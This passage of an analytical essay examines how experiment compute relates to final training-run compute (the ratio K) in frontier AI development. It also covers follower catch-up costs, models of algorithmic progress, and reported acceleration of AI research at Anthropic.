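Those figures exclude the experiments needed to get these methods working. If the experiments cost $200 million in both cases, the total falls from $402 million to $222 million, but K rises from 2 to 10. K can therefore rise because the developer found a cheaper way to do the final run, even if it spent no more on experiments.

OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, according to Epoch AI, which inferred this from the company's overall spending. Experiments may also have limited the size of GPT-5's final training run. Post-training a larger model requires more testing, and each test takes more compute because the model has to work through long tasks. With Anthropic ahead in coding and customers waiting for a model called GPT-5, OpenAI probably had neither the time nor the compute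 to post-train a model of GPT-4.5's scale.

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would noticeably enlarge the whole run. GPT-6 Astra fits this prediction. Its training took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, about 3.6 times the figure implied by GPT-4.5's chip count and training time at 40% utilisation. A forecast based on GPT-5 that final runs had stopped growing would have been wrong about a year later.

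The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Forecasting the cost of the most expensive run is therefore a poor way to forecast the cost of training the best model.

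### The cost of catching up

A company behind the leaders can run fewer experiments because others have already found out what works. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through papers and rumours, that a follower can study a leading model's behaviour or train on its output, and that sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. A follower should therefore be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs.

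MiniMax's final-run share of 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, fits this account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's 12.3% fits less well.

The difference between MiniMax and OpenAI may not be real. If the Hailuo video models are excluded, the 90% range for MiniMax's share is 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the central estimates for both other companies. Even a reliable difference would have more than one possible explanation. A company may run few experiments because it is short of money, and a company that saves on basic experiments may spend the savings on more ambitious ones. Comparing individual projects doesn't make the cause any clearer. EleutherAI followed GPT-3's recipe and had a K of about 1.5, but Olmo 3's developers could also draw on years of published work, and their K was 5.6.

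A follower also saves on the final run, because chips and algorithms improve. Matching GPT-3's predicted loss at October 2026 prices would cost about 1/23 of Lambda's figure for the original run. Newer chips and their prices reduce the cost by a factor of 7.6, and Cottier's better balance of model size and training text reduces it by a further factor of three. Other improvements since 2020, such as those in architecture and data, should lower it further.

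Amodei's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year is consistent with two figures used earlier. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.38 times as much computing each year, the cost falls 4.1-fold. At a fourfold rate, a developer with $10 million for a final run could match a $1 billion model after

ln(100) / ln(4) = 3.3 years.

If the $10 million also has to cover experiments, the wait is 3.9 years with a K of 2.2 and 4.6 years with a K of 5.6. These figures are rough because the rate of improvement could change, but a several-fold error in K shifts the date by only about a year.

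The falling price of using models is a separate trend. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level. The cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another.

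These rates can't be applied to training, because prices for users also fall when companies accept lower profit margins or serve models more efficiently, and neither makes a training run cheaper. Some ways of lowering the price raise the cost of training. For example, a developer may train a small model on far more text, even though a larger model could reach the same quality with cheaper training, because the small model costs less to run. A small model may also have been trained on the outputs of a large one, whose training costs aren't included in the small model's price.

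### Experiments as an input to progress

Experiments add to the cost of today's model, but they also lead to the methods that make later models cheaper or better. Some forecasters therefore treat experiment compute as a cause of algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute spent on researching them. The exponents β and λ are both positive. A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a higher λ means that extra compute helps more. Multiplying A by training compute gives "effective" compute, which the model converts into a time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

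Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows progress through both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. For example, if λ equals β and training and experiment compute both grow threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold, and effective compute grows ninefold. If growth in both inputs slows to 1.5-fold, growth in effective compute eventually falls to 2.25-fold.

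K connects this equation with the cost of final runs. If experiments and final runs get the same number of operations per dollar, experiment compute E is roughly (K − 1) times the compute of the final runs. A forecaster can use the growth rate of final-run compute for both inputs if K is constant, but if K rises, experiment compute grows faster than final-run compute and algorithmic progress speeds up.

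The equation leaves out researchers, which is reasonable only if experiments are the main bottleneck. Other models include both. The formula that Tadepalli uses, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, has no ceiling, so enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula allows for a ceiling:

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

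Labour and compute both start at 1, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If ρ is negative, holding one input fixed limits how much increasing the other can speed up progress. With compute fixed, unlimited labour speeds up progress at most twofold when ρ is −1, fourfold when it is −0.5 and 32-fold when it is −0.2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

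The number of experiments close to full size may matter more than total experiment compute. A company that spends ten times as much on research compute as on its final run can afford up to 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as that run. If spending on both grows at the same rate, the limit stays at 900.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made detailed predictions about experiment compute. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, and divides up the computing of a leading company, with OpenAI as the model for 2024:

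| Use | 2024 | 2026 | October–December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI models as researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving users | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Adding the first four rows and dividing by the first gives research compute relative to training runs. This ratio rises from 1.6 in 2024 to 4.2 in late 2027. Dean reasons that once AI does most of the researchers' work, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, so the company shifts compute to them. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

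The starting point of 40% was probably too high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the final training runs of released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Dean also counts training runs for unreleased models, but these would have to be very large to explain the difference.

Dean's predictions for 2026 underestimated compute spending and overestimated the largest training run. The forecast puts spending at $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, while OpenAI committed to about $50 billion. It also has a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations finishing in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest published compute estimate, came out seven months later with less than a quarter as many operations. Assigning too much compute to training runs would produce both errors, though delays or a large unreleased model could also explain the second.

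### What AI-run experiments could do to K

By 2026, AI was doing enough research that outsiders looked for an effect on the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

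The acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when other companies' models were included. Even so, many forecasters had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for the year as 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times, because ideas have become harder to find.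 Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

Tadepalli objects that experiment compute would have grown too, since faster researchers give a company reason to buy more of it. By the 0.55 and 0.45 formula, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if compute is unchanged, but only 2.5 times the labour if compute also rises 2.5-fold. Tadepalli calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half once this extra compute is counted. If Tadepalli is right, AI-run research raises K, unless final runs grow just as quickly.

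The AI researchers also use compute themselves. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace spending would rise 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace can't last, but it could turn a once negligible cost into a noticeable part of research compute. Whether this spending raises K depends on whether the company charges the agents' work to particular models.

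K may also fall if AI helps researchers learn more from each experiment, because a company could then develop a model with fewer. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If that means a shortage of experiments isn't holding researchers back, AI may already be helping in this way. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic's research compute was growing quickly at the same time, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

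Final runs could also grow faster than experiments. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies were adding computing capacity faster than they were enlarging their runs, which left room for much larger ones. A developer that has settled on a method may use its new chips for a bigger run, and K would then fall even if the developer cut no experiments.

Because there is evidence in both directions, a forecast of development cost needs a range for K as well as for growth. If the cost of a final run starts at $0.9 billion in September 2026 and grows 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $5.2 billion after two years, with a range of $3.6 billion to $7.6 billion based on the 90% range for the growth rate. For a $5.2 billion final run, development would cost $11 billion with a K of 2.2 and $29 billion with a K of 5.6, so over two years the choice of K affects the forecast more than the growth rate does.
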